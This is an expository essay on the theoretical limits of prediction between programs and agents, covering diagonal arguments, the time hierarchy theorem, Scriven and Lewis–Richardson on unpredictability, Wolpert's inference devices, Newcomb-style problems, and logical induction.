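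A forecaster that can learn to predict every sequence produced by a program shorter than n can't itself be much shorter than n. For any forecaster, we can write a program that contains it and a few extra instructions to reverse its predictions, and the forecaster will fail on the resulting sequence. If the forecaster were much shorter than n, this program would also be shorter than n, so its sequence would be one the forecaster was supposed to learn. This is true even if the forecaster has unlimited time and data.

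A short forecaster can still learn some very complex sequences. One that always predicts 0 learns any sequence that begins with a billion random bits and then continues with 0s forever. Legg also describes a single short program that learns every sequence some program can compute, provided that beyond some point the computing program produces the nth bit within 2<sup>n</sup> steps. The sequences that require long forecasters are therefore extremely slow to compute.

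A good forecaster may exist even if no one can prove that it is good. Suppose a formal system of mathematics can express claims of the form "this forecaster learns every sequence of complexity up to n" and proves only true ones. Legg shows that, once n is large enough, the system cannot prove such a claim about any forecaster. If it could, a short program could search through all proofs until it found one and then output the forecaster. The program would contain only the rules of the system and the number n, which take far fewer than n bits to write down. It would therefore be a short description of the forecaster, which is impossible because a forecaster that learns all these sequences has no short description. Legg estimates that the limit is around n = 1,000 for reasonable formal systems.

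### What the theorem does not rule out

The theorem shows that every predictor gets at least one program wrong, but not that they all get the same program wrong. If a program outputs either 0 or 1, then one of two trivial predictors, "always answer 0" and "always answer 1", is right about it. This is not very useful to someone who doesn't know which of the two to trust, but it means that the theorem cannot show any particular program to be unpredictable.

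A predictor that is allowed to abstain can be right whenever it answers. Valmari gives the example of a tester that runs a program for an enormous but fixed number of steps. If the program finishes, the tester answers that it halts. If the program repeats an earlier state exactly, the tester answers that it never halts. Otherwise, it answers "I don't know".

How often a tester has to abstain depends on the programming language. Valmari imagines a version of C++ in which a program halts immediately unless the first half of its text consists of spaces. Almost all long programs in this language halt immediately, so a simple tester can handle nearly all of them, but its success rate doesn't measure how well it handles the programs people would want to test. In some other languages, where a program can end with a block of densely packed data, every tester fails on at least a fixed fraction of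 programs, greater than zero, once the programs are long enough.

Testers do well on many programs that people actually write. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 2,328 C programs from a 2025 competition for software that checks other software. The models had to say whether each program halts on every input, or answer "unknown". GPT-5, an OpenAI model released in 2025, scored 0.98 on programs that halt and 0.97 on those that don't, on a scale where 1 means no mistakes and "unknown" counts as a mistake.

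The competition's scoring rewards caution. A model earns 2 points for correctly saying that a program halts, loses 32 for wrongly saying so, and scores 0 for answering "unknown". Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, scored 225 when it gave one answer per program and 2,895 when it answered "unknown" whenever ten attempts disagreed. The models were much worse at proving their answers. When GPT-5 correctly said that a program might run forever, it produced a valid description of an endless run only 41% of the time. The test also favours programs that can be settled, since each one came with a known answer. But it does show that a general impossibility result is a poor guide to how often prediction fails in practice.

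The theorem is compatible with an agent sometimes predicting another, and even with two agents predicting each other. Suppose that two programs each read the last line of the other's code, record a prediction, and then output heads whatever they predicted. If the last line of each is "output heads", both predictions are right. Neither program has to simulate the other, and neither uses its prediction to do the opposite.

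The diagonal argument works against a predictor only if the other program can find out what the predictor will answer and then acts against it. Many programs do neither. In matching pennies, the second player has a reason to act against a prediction but still has to find out what it is. D finds out by running all of P, so it always needs more time than P does.

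## Which of two agents can predict the other

Suppose a predictor P always answers 0 or 1 within t steps. Its liar program D runs P on D's own code and outputs the opposite of P's answer. Running P takes at most t steps, and D needs a few more to write out its own code and flip the answer. P therefore fails on a program that runs only slightly longer than P does.

A predictor with twice as much time can predict D by running it. But this predictor has its own liar program, which needs slightly more than 2t steps.

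### The time hierarchy theorem

The computer scientists Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved a general theorem of this kind in *On the Computational Complexity of Algorithms* (1965). D defeats only the predictor it contains, but the theorem requires a program that defeats every predictor with a given time limit. That program can't contain all of them, so it takes a predictor's code as input and simulates it.

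Let f(n) be the number of steps that a program may take on an input of n symbols, for instance n<sup>2</sup>. Let H be a program that takes the code of a program p as input, simulates p on that code for up to f(n) steps, and outputs the opposite of p's answer, or 0 if p has not answered by then. Any program that always answers within f(n) steps disagrees with H when given its own code, so no program with this time limit can match H's output on every input.

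H takes more than f(n) steps because, like Turing's universal machine, it needs several steps to simulate each step of p. This overhead grows if p uses many tapes, since H has to fit their contents onto the few it has. With Hartmanis and Stearns's method, simulating t steps could take about t<sup>2</sup> steps. In 1966, Fred Hennie and Stearns reduced this to about t log t. The base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20, so simulating a million steps takes about 20 million steps, multiplied by a constant that depends on p.

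The usual form of the theorem follows from this. Suppose that g(n) grows faster than f(n) log f(n), and that a program can compute g(n) in about g(n) steps. Then there is a yes-or-no problem that some program can solve within g(n) steps but no program can solve within f(n) steps. For example, some problem can be solved in n<sup>3</sup> steps but not in n<sup>2</sup>. The constant does not affect this result, because every program has longer versions with extra instructions that never run, and H can finish simulating a long enough version within g(n) steps.

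This theorem has a complete proof. Many other results about how long problems take depend on conjectures, but this one does not.

Some slow programs are easy to predict, which is consistent with the theorem. A program that counts to a trillion and then outputs heads takes a long time to run, but anyone who reads its last line knows what it will output. Only some slow programs have no shortcut, and a program whose goal is to be unpredictable can be one of them if it has enough time.

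### Scriven's unpredictable person

The philosopher Michael Scriven made a similar argument about people in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965). He imagines a predictor with some information about a person who must choose between two or more alternatives. The person cares more about doing something the predictor has not predicted than about any difference between the alternatives. Scriven calls such a person contrapredictive. Suppose that one option is worth $5 to them, the other $3, and surprising the predictor an extra $4. If the predictor expects them to take the $5 option, they take the other one, which is now worth $7. If the predictor expects the $3 option, they take the $5 one and get $9.

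The person also knows what information the predictor has, and can work out everything that follows from it before choosing. Suppose the information implied that the person would choose A. The person would work this out and choose something else, so the prediction would be wrong. The information therefore implies either a false prediction or none at all.

Announcing a prediction can change what people do, and the usual remedy is to keep it secret. Secrecy doesn't help here, because the person can work out the prediction without hearing it. If the information implies no prediction, there is nothing to keep secret. Scriven points out that a prediction that can't be made, unlike a secret one, is not a prediction.

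An onlooker might still predict the person by working out the predictor's answer and ruling it out, but this helps very little if there are many alternatives. The person may also want to defy the onlooker. Someone with n alternatives can defy up to n − 1 predictors at once, because at least one alternative remains that none of them predicted.

Another objection is that if the predictor knew everything about the person, the person would have to do what the predictor expected. Scriven answers with an experiment. Somebody who knows very little guesses whether Scriven will turn left or right and announces the guess, and Scriven turns the other way. An all-knowing predictor would have had to say either left or right, so each guess has a one-half chance of matching what that predictor would have said. After ten rounds, the chance that no guess matched is 1 in 1,024, so Scriven has almost certainly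 defied the all-knowing predictor's answer at least once. This is good evidence that people can do the opposite of a prediction they hear, but not that they can always work out a prediction that nobody tells them.

The argument doesn't need randomness. A person could make prediction difficult by rolling dice to choose among n options, but a guess would still be right one time in n. The argument doesn't need a human being either, since Scriven notes that it would be simple to program a computer with the same motive. Such a computer would be much like the liar program D, except that D has P built in and always has time to run it, whereas Scriven assumes that the person has enough time.

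### Lewis and Richardson's reply

Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), object to this assumption. The predictor's failure is interesting only if the predictor had enough time to finish; otherwise, it was just too slow. The person trying to escape prediction, whom they call the avoider, also needs enough time to work out the prediction, or the prediction may turn out right. But the time each needs depends on how much calculation the other does. Scriven's argument requires that both can have enough time in the same case. Lewis and Richardson call this the Compatibility Premise, and they see no reason to accept it.

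If the predictor and the avoider are programs that simulate each other, each can finish only if it has more steps available than the other uses.

| Predictor's limit | Avoider's limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 steps | 1,000 steps | The avoider runs out of time and makes a default choice, which the predictor foresees |
| 1,000 steps | 2,000 steps | The predictor runs out of time and guesses, and the avoider works out the guess and does something else |
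| 1,000 steps | 1,000 steps | Neither finishes, so the predictor's guess may or may not match the avoider's default |

For both to finish, each would need more steps than the other, which is impossible.

The predictor and the avoider can't both finish by any other method either. A predictor that has all the relevant facts and makes no mistakes must be right if it finishes. But if the avoider also finishes, it does something other than what was predicted, and the prediction is wrong. Lewis and Richardson therefore conclude that Scriven has shown that the Compatibility Premise is false, not that anybody is unpredictable.

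They think an ambiguity in ordinary language makes the premise easy to miss. Against any given avoider, a predictor with enough time can finish, and against any given predictor, an avoider with enough time can finish. Someone might sum this up as "both can have enough time to finish", but that could also mean that both can have enough time against each other at the same time, which does not follow.

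Lewis and Richardson agree that every possible predictor fails against some possible avoider. Scriven wanted to show the stronger claim that some possible avoider defeats every possible predictor, and supports it by comparison with Gödel's theorem. Gödel's theorem shows that every formal system of a certain kind leaves some formula unproved. It does not provide a single formula that no system can prove, so the comparison supports only the weaker claim. Liar programs also support only the weaker claim, since each defeats one predictor but not all.

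An avoider with no time limit could defeat every time-limited predictor, because it could keep calculating until it either learned the prediction or established that the predictor would never make one. But if avoiders can be unlimited, predictors can be too, and when an unlimited avoider meets an unlimited predictor, neither ever stops. Lewis and Richardson reply that endless calculation is impossible even in principle. This reply does not apply to Turing machines, which can run forever, but an avoider that runs forever never makes a choice for the predictor to get wrong.

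### Wolpert's inference devices

In *Physical limits of inference* (2007), the physicist David Wolpert found a limit on mutual prediction that holds even if both sides have unlimited time. He starts with the set of all possible histories of the universe. Anything someone might want to predict has a value in each history. For example, the sky at noon tomorrow is cloudy in some histories and clear in others. Γ stands for whatever a device is trying to predict.

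An inference device consists of two functions. The setup function X gives the device's configuration in each history, including any question that somebody has asked it. The conclusion function Y gives its answer, which is yes in some histories and no in others. The device weakly infers Γ if, for every possible value γ of Γ, there is a setup x with the following property:

> In every history where X = x, the device answers yes if Γ = γ and no otherwise.

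In other words, for every question of the form "Is Γ equal to γ?", some setup guarantees a correct answer.

Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, gives a small example with only three histories.

| History | Setup X | Answer Y | Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | yes | 1 |
| b | 2 | no | 1 |
| c | 1 | no | 2 |

Setup 1 correctly answers "Is Γ equal to 1?" because the device answers yes in history a, where Γ is 1, and no in history c, where Γ is 2. Setup 2 correctly answers "Is Γ equal to 2?" because it occurs only in history b, where the device answers no and Γ is 1. Each question has a setup that answers it correctly, so the device weakly infers Γ.

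This definition is generous. In setup 2, the device always answers no and is right only because Γ is never 2 there. A device doesn't have to understand the question, or even answer before the event. This makes Wolpert's impossibility results stronger, because a device that can't meet this definition can't meet a stricter one either.

#### No device infers everything

Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect, now known as Laplace's demon, that knew every force and position in nature and could calculate the whole future. Wolpert's first demon theorem is that, for any device, there is something it does not infer. The proof takes the device's own answer as the thing to be inferred. One question about that answer is "Is your answer no?" If the device answers yes, the correct answer was no, and if it answers no, the correct answer was yes, so no setup gives a correct answer.

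The question that defeats a device doesn't have to mention the device. Under the laws of physics, the states the universe could be in at 11 a.m. while the demon is thinking "yes" lead to a certain set of states at noon. Before 11, the demon is asked whether the universe will be in a state outside this set at noon. It can't give the correct answer at 11, even if somebody has already told it the answer. A team of demons, with an overseer who decides which of them should answer each question, also counts as a single device, so some other question defeats it.

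This is the liar paradox again, but it requires no code. It doesn't show that there is a fact the demon can't know. Someone who has decided to say no knows what they are about to say, but they can't report it by correctly answering "Is your answer no?"

#### No two devices infer each other

Wolpert's second demon theorem is that no two distinguishable devices can weakly infer each other's answers. He calls two devices distinguishable if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other.

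Suppose that the two devices, which Wolpert calls Bob and Alice in one example, can infer each other. Then Bob has a setup in which he correctly answers "Is Alice's answer yes?", so his answer is always the same as hers. Alice has a setup in which she correctly answers "Is Bob's answer no?", so her answer is always the opposite of his. Because the devices are distinguishable, both setups occur together in some history, where their answers must be both the same and opposite, which is a contradiction. In matching pennies, Bob would be the player who tries to match and Alice the player who tries to differ.

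Wolpert also illustrates the theorem with a grid in which each cell holds a purple particle and a yellow particle, each with spin up or down. The purple device's setup selects a row, the yellow device's setup selects a column, and each device's answer is the spin of the particle of its color in the selected cell. The table shows one possible pattern of matching and opposite spins.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
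|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | same | same | same |
| Row 2 | opposite | opposite | opposite |
| Row 3 | same | opposite | same |

The purple device infers the yellow one because row 1 guarantees the same answer and row 2 guarantees the opposite answer. For the yellow device to infer the purple one, it would need one column containing only "same" and another containing only "opposite". Neither can exist, because every column has "same" in row 1 and "opposite" in row 2.

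Three devices can infer each other in a ring even if every two of them are distinguishable. Suppose each device has one setup in which it copies the next device's answer and another in which it reverses it, and the number of devices set to reverse is always even. Any two devices can then have any combination of setups, because the third can be set to keep the number even. The answers around the ring are always consistent, because an even number of reversals cancels out. If every combination of all three setups could occur, some would have an odd number of reversals, and the ring would be impossible.

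#### Negated questions and occasional mistakes

Wolpert requires a device to answer every question about the value of Γ, and remarks that many of the results depend on this. The second theorem fails without this requirement. If Bob and Alice only have to answer "Is the other's answer yes?", they can both be right by always giving the same answer.

Adding the question "Is the other's answer no?" matters even though anyone who knows the answer to one question knows the answer to both. To answer the new question, Bob has to reverse his own answer, which is what Alice is trying to predict. Suppose instead that Bob and Alice each write a word in a notebook before they answer, always the same word, and that the questions are about each other's notebooks. Each can then answer both questions correctly, whatever the other's setup is. The theorem therefore allows two agents to know a great deal about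 each other, but they cannot always predict each other's final answers when those answers can depend on the predictions, as the moves do in matching pennies.

The theorem also depends on requiring guaranteed correct answers. Wolpert measures accuracy on a scale where 1 means always right and 0 means no better than chance, and averages over the two questions each device must answer. Suppose Bob and Alice each have one setup for copying and one for reversing. If both are copying, they give the same answer, and otherwise they give opposite answers. A reversing device is then always right, and a copying device is wrong only if the other is reversing.

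Now suppose both devices are copying with probability 0.94, and each of the other three combinations has probability 0.02. The devices are still distinguishable, because all four combinations can occur. A copying device is right with probability 0.94/0.96, or about 98%. Each device has an accuracy of about 0.98 on Wolpert's scale, and we can bring both accuracies as close to 1 as we like by making the other combinations rarer. Wolpert says the theorem is then "barely true".

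If the setups are independent and each is equally likely to be copying or reversing, a stronger limit returns, and the product of the two accuracies cannot exceed ¼. In the example, each device is always right when reversing and right half the time when copying, so each has an accuracy of ½. If Bob were always right, Alice could do no better than chance. Two agents can therefore predict each other well if they rarely try to defy each other, but not if they do so often and unpredictably.

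### Newcomb's problem

In matching pennies, a player who can predict the other always wins, but in other games it can be better to be predictable. The best-known example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent may take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

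| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for taking both boxes is that the money is already in place, so taking both yields $1,000 more whatever the closed box contains. The argument for taking one box is that agents who do so usually get $1,000,000, while agents who take both usually get $1,000.

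The second argument works even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance. If it is right with probability p whichever choice the agent makes, agents who take one box get an average of 1,000,000p dollars, and those who take both get an average of 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − p) dollars. Taking one box has the higher average whenever p is above 0.5005.

Causal decision theory evaluates each action only by what the action causes, so it recommends taking both boxes. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) rejects this advice for problems of this kind. It considers a prisoner's dilemma between two identical deterministic programs. If the other program cooperates with some fixed probability p, a player gets an average of 2p points by cooperating and 2p + 1 by defecting, so causal decision theory recommends defecting. But identical programs always make the same move,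 so each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that many decision theorists still consider it rational to defect against a copy of oneself.

Being predictable can also protect an agent from threats. In another of their examples, a researcher who can perfectly predict an automated stock trader can release a virus that would cost each of them at least $150 million. The trader can stop the damage by paying the researcher $100 million. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper for the trader. But the researcher will release it only if confident that the trader will pay, so a trader that would refuse never receives the threat.

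### The agent that simulates its predictor

In 2010, Gary Drescher proposed a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. The predictor can't simulate the agent, but it can reason about the agent's code in general terms. The agent can simulate the predictor, so it can find out whether the closed box contains $1,000,000 or nothing before it chooses. Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only the closed box, whatever the closed box contains, so the agent takes both. The predictor can work this out without simulating the agent, so it leaves the closed box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. A weaker agent that couldn't simulate the predictor might have taken only the closed box and received $1,000,000.

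Vladimir Slepnev modeled the problem formally, with both the agent and the predictor searching for proofs. The agent first looks for a proof that one of its actions leads to $1,001,000, then for a proof that one leads to $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0. It chooses the first action for which it finds such a proof, and takes both boxes if it finds none. The predictor looks for a proof of what the agent will do, and fills the closed box only if it proves that the agent will take that box alone.

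The two agents use different axioms. Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is stronger and can prove that everything PA proves about the whole numbers is true. PA can't prove this about itself or about ZFC. Both can prove the output of any program that halts, by following it step by step.

Suppose the predictor searches through all proofs in PA, while the agent searches only ZFC proofs up to some large length N. The agent's search is finite, so PA can prove what the agent will do. ZFC can prove this, and also that PA will not prove anything false about the agent. The agent can therefore prove that the predictor will fill the box if and only if the agent takes one box, and from this it proves that taking one box leads to $1,000,000.

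The agent first looks for a proof that some choice yields $1,001,000. If it found such a proof for taking both boxes, it would take both. The predictor would foresee this and leave out the $1,000,000, so the agent would get only $1,000. ZFC could then both prove and disprove the same statement, which is impossible if ZFC is consistent. The same reasoning rules out the other misleading proofs. So the agent takes one box, the predictor proves that it will, and the agent gets $1,000,000.

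If the searches are swapped, the predictor searches ZFC proofs up to length N, and the agent searches all proofs in PA. The agent now needs a halting oracle, because an ordinary program would never finish an unsuccessful search through infinitely many proofs. Since the predictor's search is finite, PA can prove whether the closed box will be full. If it will be full, the agent finds a proof that taking both boxes leads to $1,001,000, and takes both. If it will be empty, the agent finds no proof of a larger amount before it finds one that taking both boxes leads to $1,000, so it again takes both. All this has a short proof in ZFC, so the predictor proves that the agent will take both boxes and leaves the closed box empty.

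| | Predictor searches all of PA, agent searches ZFC up to N | Predictor searches ZFC up to N, agent searches all of PA |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent proves | The prediction will match its choice | What the prediction is |
| What the agent takes | One box | Both boxes |
| What the agent gets | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

The predictor is right in both cases. The agent does well when it can prove that the predictor is reliable without learning the prediction, but badly when it learns the prediction and treats it as a fixed fact.

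In the second case, the agent does have an excuse, because PA cannot prove that ZFC is consistent and so the agent has no proof that the predictor is reliable. But a short program that simply takes one box would receive $1,000,000 from the same predictor, because ZFC can easily prove what that program will do. One proposed solution is for a powerful agent to decide before it simulates the predictor, using so little computation that the predictor can follow its reasoning. Nobody in the original discussion knew how to turn this into a general rule for when to stop thinking.

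### The number-writing game

Slepnev also described a game in which a better predictor earns less. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, a human plays against an agent that can fully simulate the human. Each writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

The human can't simulate the agent but has heard that it is a very good predictor. The human therefore writes 9, expecting the agent to predict this and write 1. The agent simulates the human, predicts the 9, and writes 1, because any other number would earn it nothing. The agent gets $1 and the human gets $9.

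The human could not safely ask for more. If the human wrote 10, the agent would get nothing no matter what it wrote, so it would have no reason to write 0 rather than a number that also left the human with nothing.

The human needs to know only that the agent will choose the best response to whatever it predicts. The agent simulates the human completely and ends up with less than the human does. Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that greater predictive power can harm an agent in this way. However, the human's reasoning works only against a good predictor. If two people who can't predict each other both write 9, neither gets anything.

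The agent could ignore its prediction and always write 5. A human who knew this would also write 5, and each would get $5. But the human in the story doesn't know the details of the agent's program. If that human still wrote 9, the agent would get nothing instead of $1. So ignoring a prediction helps only if the other player can foresee that the agent will ignore it.

### Are these problems fair?

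Some critics complain that the problem of an agent simulating its predictor reveals little about how well agents make decisions, much like a game that paid them only for choosing the first option in alphabetical order. The *Agent Simulates Predictor* page on LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of this discussion, lists a post in which Chris Leong asks whether the problem is "fair".

The argument that the problem is unfair is that an agent's payoff depends on how it reaches its decision, not only on what it decides. Suppose two agents both take one box. One has a short program that the predictor can easily analyse, so it gets $1,000,000. The other reaches the same decision through a simulation too long for the predictor to follow, so the predictor can't prove what it will choose and leaves the box empty. In the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem, a perfect predictor would give both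 agents $1,000,000.

The problem can be defended as fair because the predictor tries only to predict the choice, and it fills the box whenever it can establish that the agent will take one box, whatever method the agent uses to decide. Even an agent with enormous computing power can get the money if it makes its decision easy to predict. People also have to decide whether to trust others whose reasoning they can only partly follow. The objection that the problem is unfair is strong if the aim is to compare choices regardless of how agents reach them, but much weaker if the aim is to design an agent that others will try to predict, because the designer can choose a method they can follow.

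The objection has little force in the number-writing game, because the payments depend only on the two numbers. The human relies on what the agent will write in response to a 9, not on how it predicts the 9. An agent that couldn't predict at all would respond the same way if it saw the human's number before writing its own. Simulating the human therefore puts the agent in the position of moving second, and in this game the player who moves first can take $9.

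## Assigning probabilities to outputs that have not been computed

An agent that doesn't have time to compute another program's output may still be able to estimate it. For example, a player in matching pennies who assigns a probability of 0.7 to the opponent playing heads has a reason to prefer one move. Ordinary probability theory does not allow for such an estimate when the player has the opponent's code, because it assumes that reasoners know every logical consequence of what they know.

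### Why coherent probabilities leave no doubt

An assignment of probabilities to sentences is coherent if it gives probability 1 to every sentence that the axioms prove, gives 0 to every sentence that they refute, and gives "A or B" the sum of the probabilities of A and B whenever A and B can't both be true. Gaifman gave a definition of this kind in 1964.

Garrabrant and colleagues use a digit of pi to illustrate what philosophers call the problem of logical omniscience. If the 87,653rd digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies that it is, because a theorem follows from any sentence. A sentence can't be less probable than one that implies it, so a coherent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised this problem by 1950.

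If a program halts and outputs 0 or 1, axioms such as PA either prove or refute the sentence "this program outputs 1", so a coherent assignment gives it probability 1 or 0. A program that could compute a coherent assignment could therefore predict the output of every such program. It would compute the probability of "this program outputs 1" to within ¼, then answer 1 if the result was above ½ and 0 otherwise. But for any such predictor, the liar program D outputs the opposite of the predictor's answer, so no program can compute a coherent assignment.

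When Mercier and colleagues require probability 1 only for provable sentences, rather than for every truth of arithmetic, a formula can define some of the assignments, but still no program can compute any of them.

The usual argument for coherence is that someone with incoherent probabilities can fall victim to a Dutch book, a set of bets that is certain to lose money for the person who accepts it. But a bookie can also guarantee a win just by knowing a logical fact that the other person doesn't, a point Garrabrant and colleagues credit to the philosopher Ellery Eells. Suppose a person with no shortcut for the digits of pi will buy or sell, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if a certain digit is a 7. A bookie who has computed the digit will buy the ticket if it is a 7 and sell one if it is not, and wins either way. Avoiding every such loss would require logical omniscience, so a standard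 for ordinary reasoners has to be weaker.

### Early proposals

The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed weaker standards in 1967. One idea is to let a sentence be less probable than another that implies it until somebody proves the implication. Garrabrant and colleagues consider their approach similar in spirit, but object that this rule doesn't specify what the probability should be before the proof is found. A player who has not finished running the opponent's code needs a probability before the proof is found.

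Gaifman's 1964 work also suggested that as a reasoner checks more and more cases of a true claim about all whole numbers, the claim's probability should approach 1. For example, "this program never halts" means that for every n, the program is still running after n steps. If the claim is true, someone who watches the program run for longer and longer should become ever surer of it. No computable method can meet this standard and also have probabilities that become coherent in the limit. Marcus Hutter and others defined an assignment in 2013 that meets Gaifman's standard, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed that no program can even approximate that assignment.

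Demski described a different method in 2012, which a program can carry out and whose probabilities become coherent in the limit. This solves the problem of computability, but convergence alone is a weak requirement. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a trivial method also ends up with probability 1 for exactly the provable sentences. It starts every sentence at probability 0, searches through all proofs, and changes a sentence's probability to 1 when it finds a proof.

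This method is useless for prediction because it gives "the program outputs 1" probability 0 until it has found a proof, which may take as long as running the program. A predictor needs sensible probabilities before the run is over, and coherence in the limit doesn't guarantee them. A method could give probability 1 to both "the program outputs 0" and "the program outputs 1" until the run was over and still be coherent in the limit.

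### Sentences as shares

Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, treats probabilities as prices. Each sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. The reasoner lists prices every day and has to buy or sell shares at those prices.

A theorem prover produces a growing list of theorems. By day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The theorem stating a slow program's output appears late on this list, because a proof that follows the program step by step is long.

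The prices face traders, which are programs that look for mistakes in them. On day n, a trader writes down how many shares of each sentence it will buy or sell, depending on the prices up to and including that day's. There are two restrictions:

- The trader must write its strategy in polynomial time, which means that some fixed polynomial in n, such as n<sup>3</sup>, limits the number of steps it takes on day n.
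- The strategy must be continuous, so that a tiny change in a price causes only a tiny change in the order.

Garrabrant and colleagues give an example of one day's trades by a trader that knows some arithmetic and bets against Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

| Sentence | Price | Order | Cost to the trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 = 2 | 90 cents | Buy 4 shares | $3.60 |
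| 1 + 1 ≠ 2 | 5 cents | Sell 3 shares | −$0.15 |
| Goldbach's conjecture | 98 cents | Sell 1 share | −$0.98 |

The trader pays $2.47 in total. The four shares of "1 + 1 = 2" pay $4, and if Goldbach's conjecture is true, the trader owes $1 on the share it sold. The trader therefore gains $0.53 if the conjecture is true and $1.53 if it is false.

The value of a trader's holdings usually depends on sentences the theorem prover has not settled yet, so the definition of exploitation covers every way of labelling sentences true or false that fits the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the market if, across all days and all such labellings, the value of its holdings never falls below some fixed amount but has no upper limit.

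Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 cents, and a trader buys one share every day. If the theorem prover publishes the sentence on day 10, the trader has risked at most $4.50 before then. From day 10, every share is certain to pay $1, so the trader gains 50 cents a day forever and exploits the market. Without the limit on losses, a trader could count as exploiting the market by making ever larger bets and happening to win some of them.

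A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves or refutes. Suppose the axioms prove "P or Q" but settle neither P nor Q, and a share of P costs 20 cents and a share of Q costs 30 cents. The trader can buy ten shares of each for a total of $5. Once the theorem prover has published "P or Q", every remaining labelling makes at least one of P and Q true, so the trader's shares are worth at least $10 in total.

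A logical inductor is a computable sequence of daily prices that no polynomial-time trader can exploit, meaning that no such trader can keep winning without limit while its possible losses stay limited. A trader who happens to know a particular digit of pi can still win some money at these prices.

### How to set the prices

The traders' orders depend on the prices, and the prices depend on the orders. Two players who predict each other face a similar circularity, but here the continuity requirement makes it possible to find a fixed point.

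Suppose first that there is only one trader and one sentence, and that at a price of x dollars the trader buys 0.7 − x shares, where a negative number means selling. At a price of 70 cents, it doesn't trade, so it can't make a profit. If the trader instead bought one share whenever the price was below 50 cents and sold one share otherwise, it would trade at every price. The continuity requirement excludes this strategy because it jumps from buying to selling at 50 cents.

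With many sentences, the proof adjusts each sentence's price by adding the number of shares the trader would buy at the current prices, or subtracting the number it would sell, and keeping the result between 0 and 1. This rule is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't profit whatever turns out to be true. A program can find prices close enough to these by trying fractions until the trader can gain at most 2<sup>−n</sup> dollars on day n, which keeps the trader's total gain below $1.

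A single set of prices has to withstand every polynomial-time trader, and there are infinitely many. The algorithm deals with them in three steps:

1. It lists them all by pairing every program with every polynomial and stopping the program when it reaches that number of steps.
2. It gives each trader various budgets and scales down any order that could lose more than the budget.
3. It combines the results into one large trader. The kth trader on the list joins on day k, and later traders and larger budgets get less weight, so that all possible losses together come to at most $2.

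If any trader on the list exploited the market, the combined trader would too, because the others could cancel at most $2 of that trader's unlimited gains. But the algorithm sets each day's prices so that the combined trader gains less than $1 in total. So no trader exploits the market.

The first step is possible because a program with a step limit always stops. Solomonoff's forecaster has no such list of programs that are guaranteed to stop.

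### What the prices predict before a program finishes

Suppose a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but the axioms don't prove this as a general rule. Consider the sentences "the output on input 1 is 0, 1 or 2", "the output on input 2 is 0, 1 or 2", and so on. Each can be written down quickly and proved by running the program. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the probability their algorithm assigns to the nth sentence on day n approaches 1 as n grows, even if running the program on input n would take far more than n days.

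If the price didn't approach $1, it would be below, say, 99 cents on infinitely many of these days. A trader could buy one share on such a day, wait until the theorem prover published the sentence, and then buy again the next time the price was that low. It would gain at least a cent each time and never have more than $1 at risk. This trader would exploit the market without using any information about how the program works.

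The theorem doesn't establish which of the three outputs is right, but the prices of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" come to total about $1 in the same timely way. Otherwise, a trader could profit by buying one share of each when the total was too low, or selling one of each when it was too high.

#### Digits that look random

When there is no efficient way to tell which sentences in a sequence are true, the assigned probabilities approach the frequency of true sentences. One example is the sequence in which sentence n is the claim that the digit of pi in position Ack(n, n) is a 7. Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that Ack(4, 4) has more digits than anyone could write down.

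Suppose a tenth of these digits are 7s, and no polynomial-time rule, even one that uses the market's prices, can select an infinite subset in which 7s are more or less common. Then the price of sentence n on day n approaches 10 cents. If it kept falling to 9 cents, a trader could buy on those days and gain an average of a cent per share.

For the nth digit of pi itself, the prices would instead approach $0 or $1, depending on the digit, because a trader can compute it in time polynomial in n. Assigning a digit a probability of 10% therefore makes sense only given a limit on computing time.

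It can be hard to judge such probabilities by their track record. Suppose that one distant digit of pi decides whether the first sentence is true, another decides the next 10 sentences together, another the next 100, and so on, with each group true if its digit is even. The right price for each sentence is then 50 cents, but if a group of a billion sentences turns out to be true, the prices will seem to have been much too low. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices still approach 50 cents in this case, again assuming that the digits are hard to predict.

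#### Programs that halt and programs that don't

The theorems about halting apply to any endless series of programs generated by a polynomial-time method. If all the programs halt, the price on day n of "program n halts" approaches $1, however long the programs run. If, for each program, the axioms prove that it never halts, the price approaches $0.

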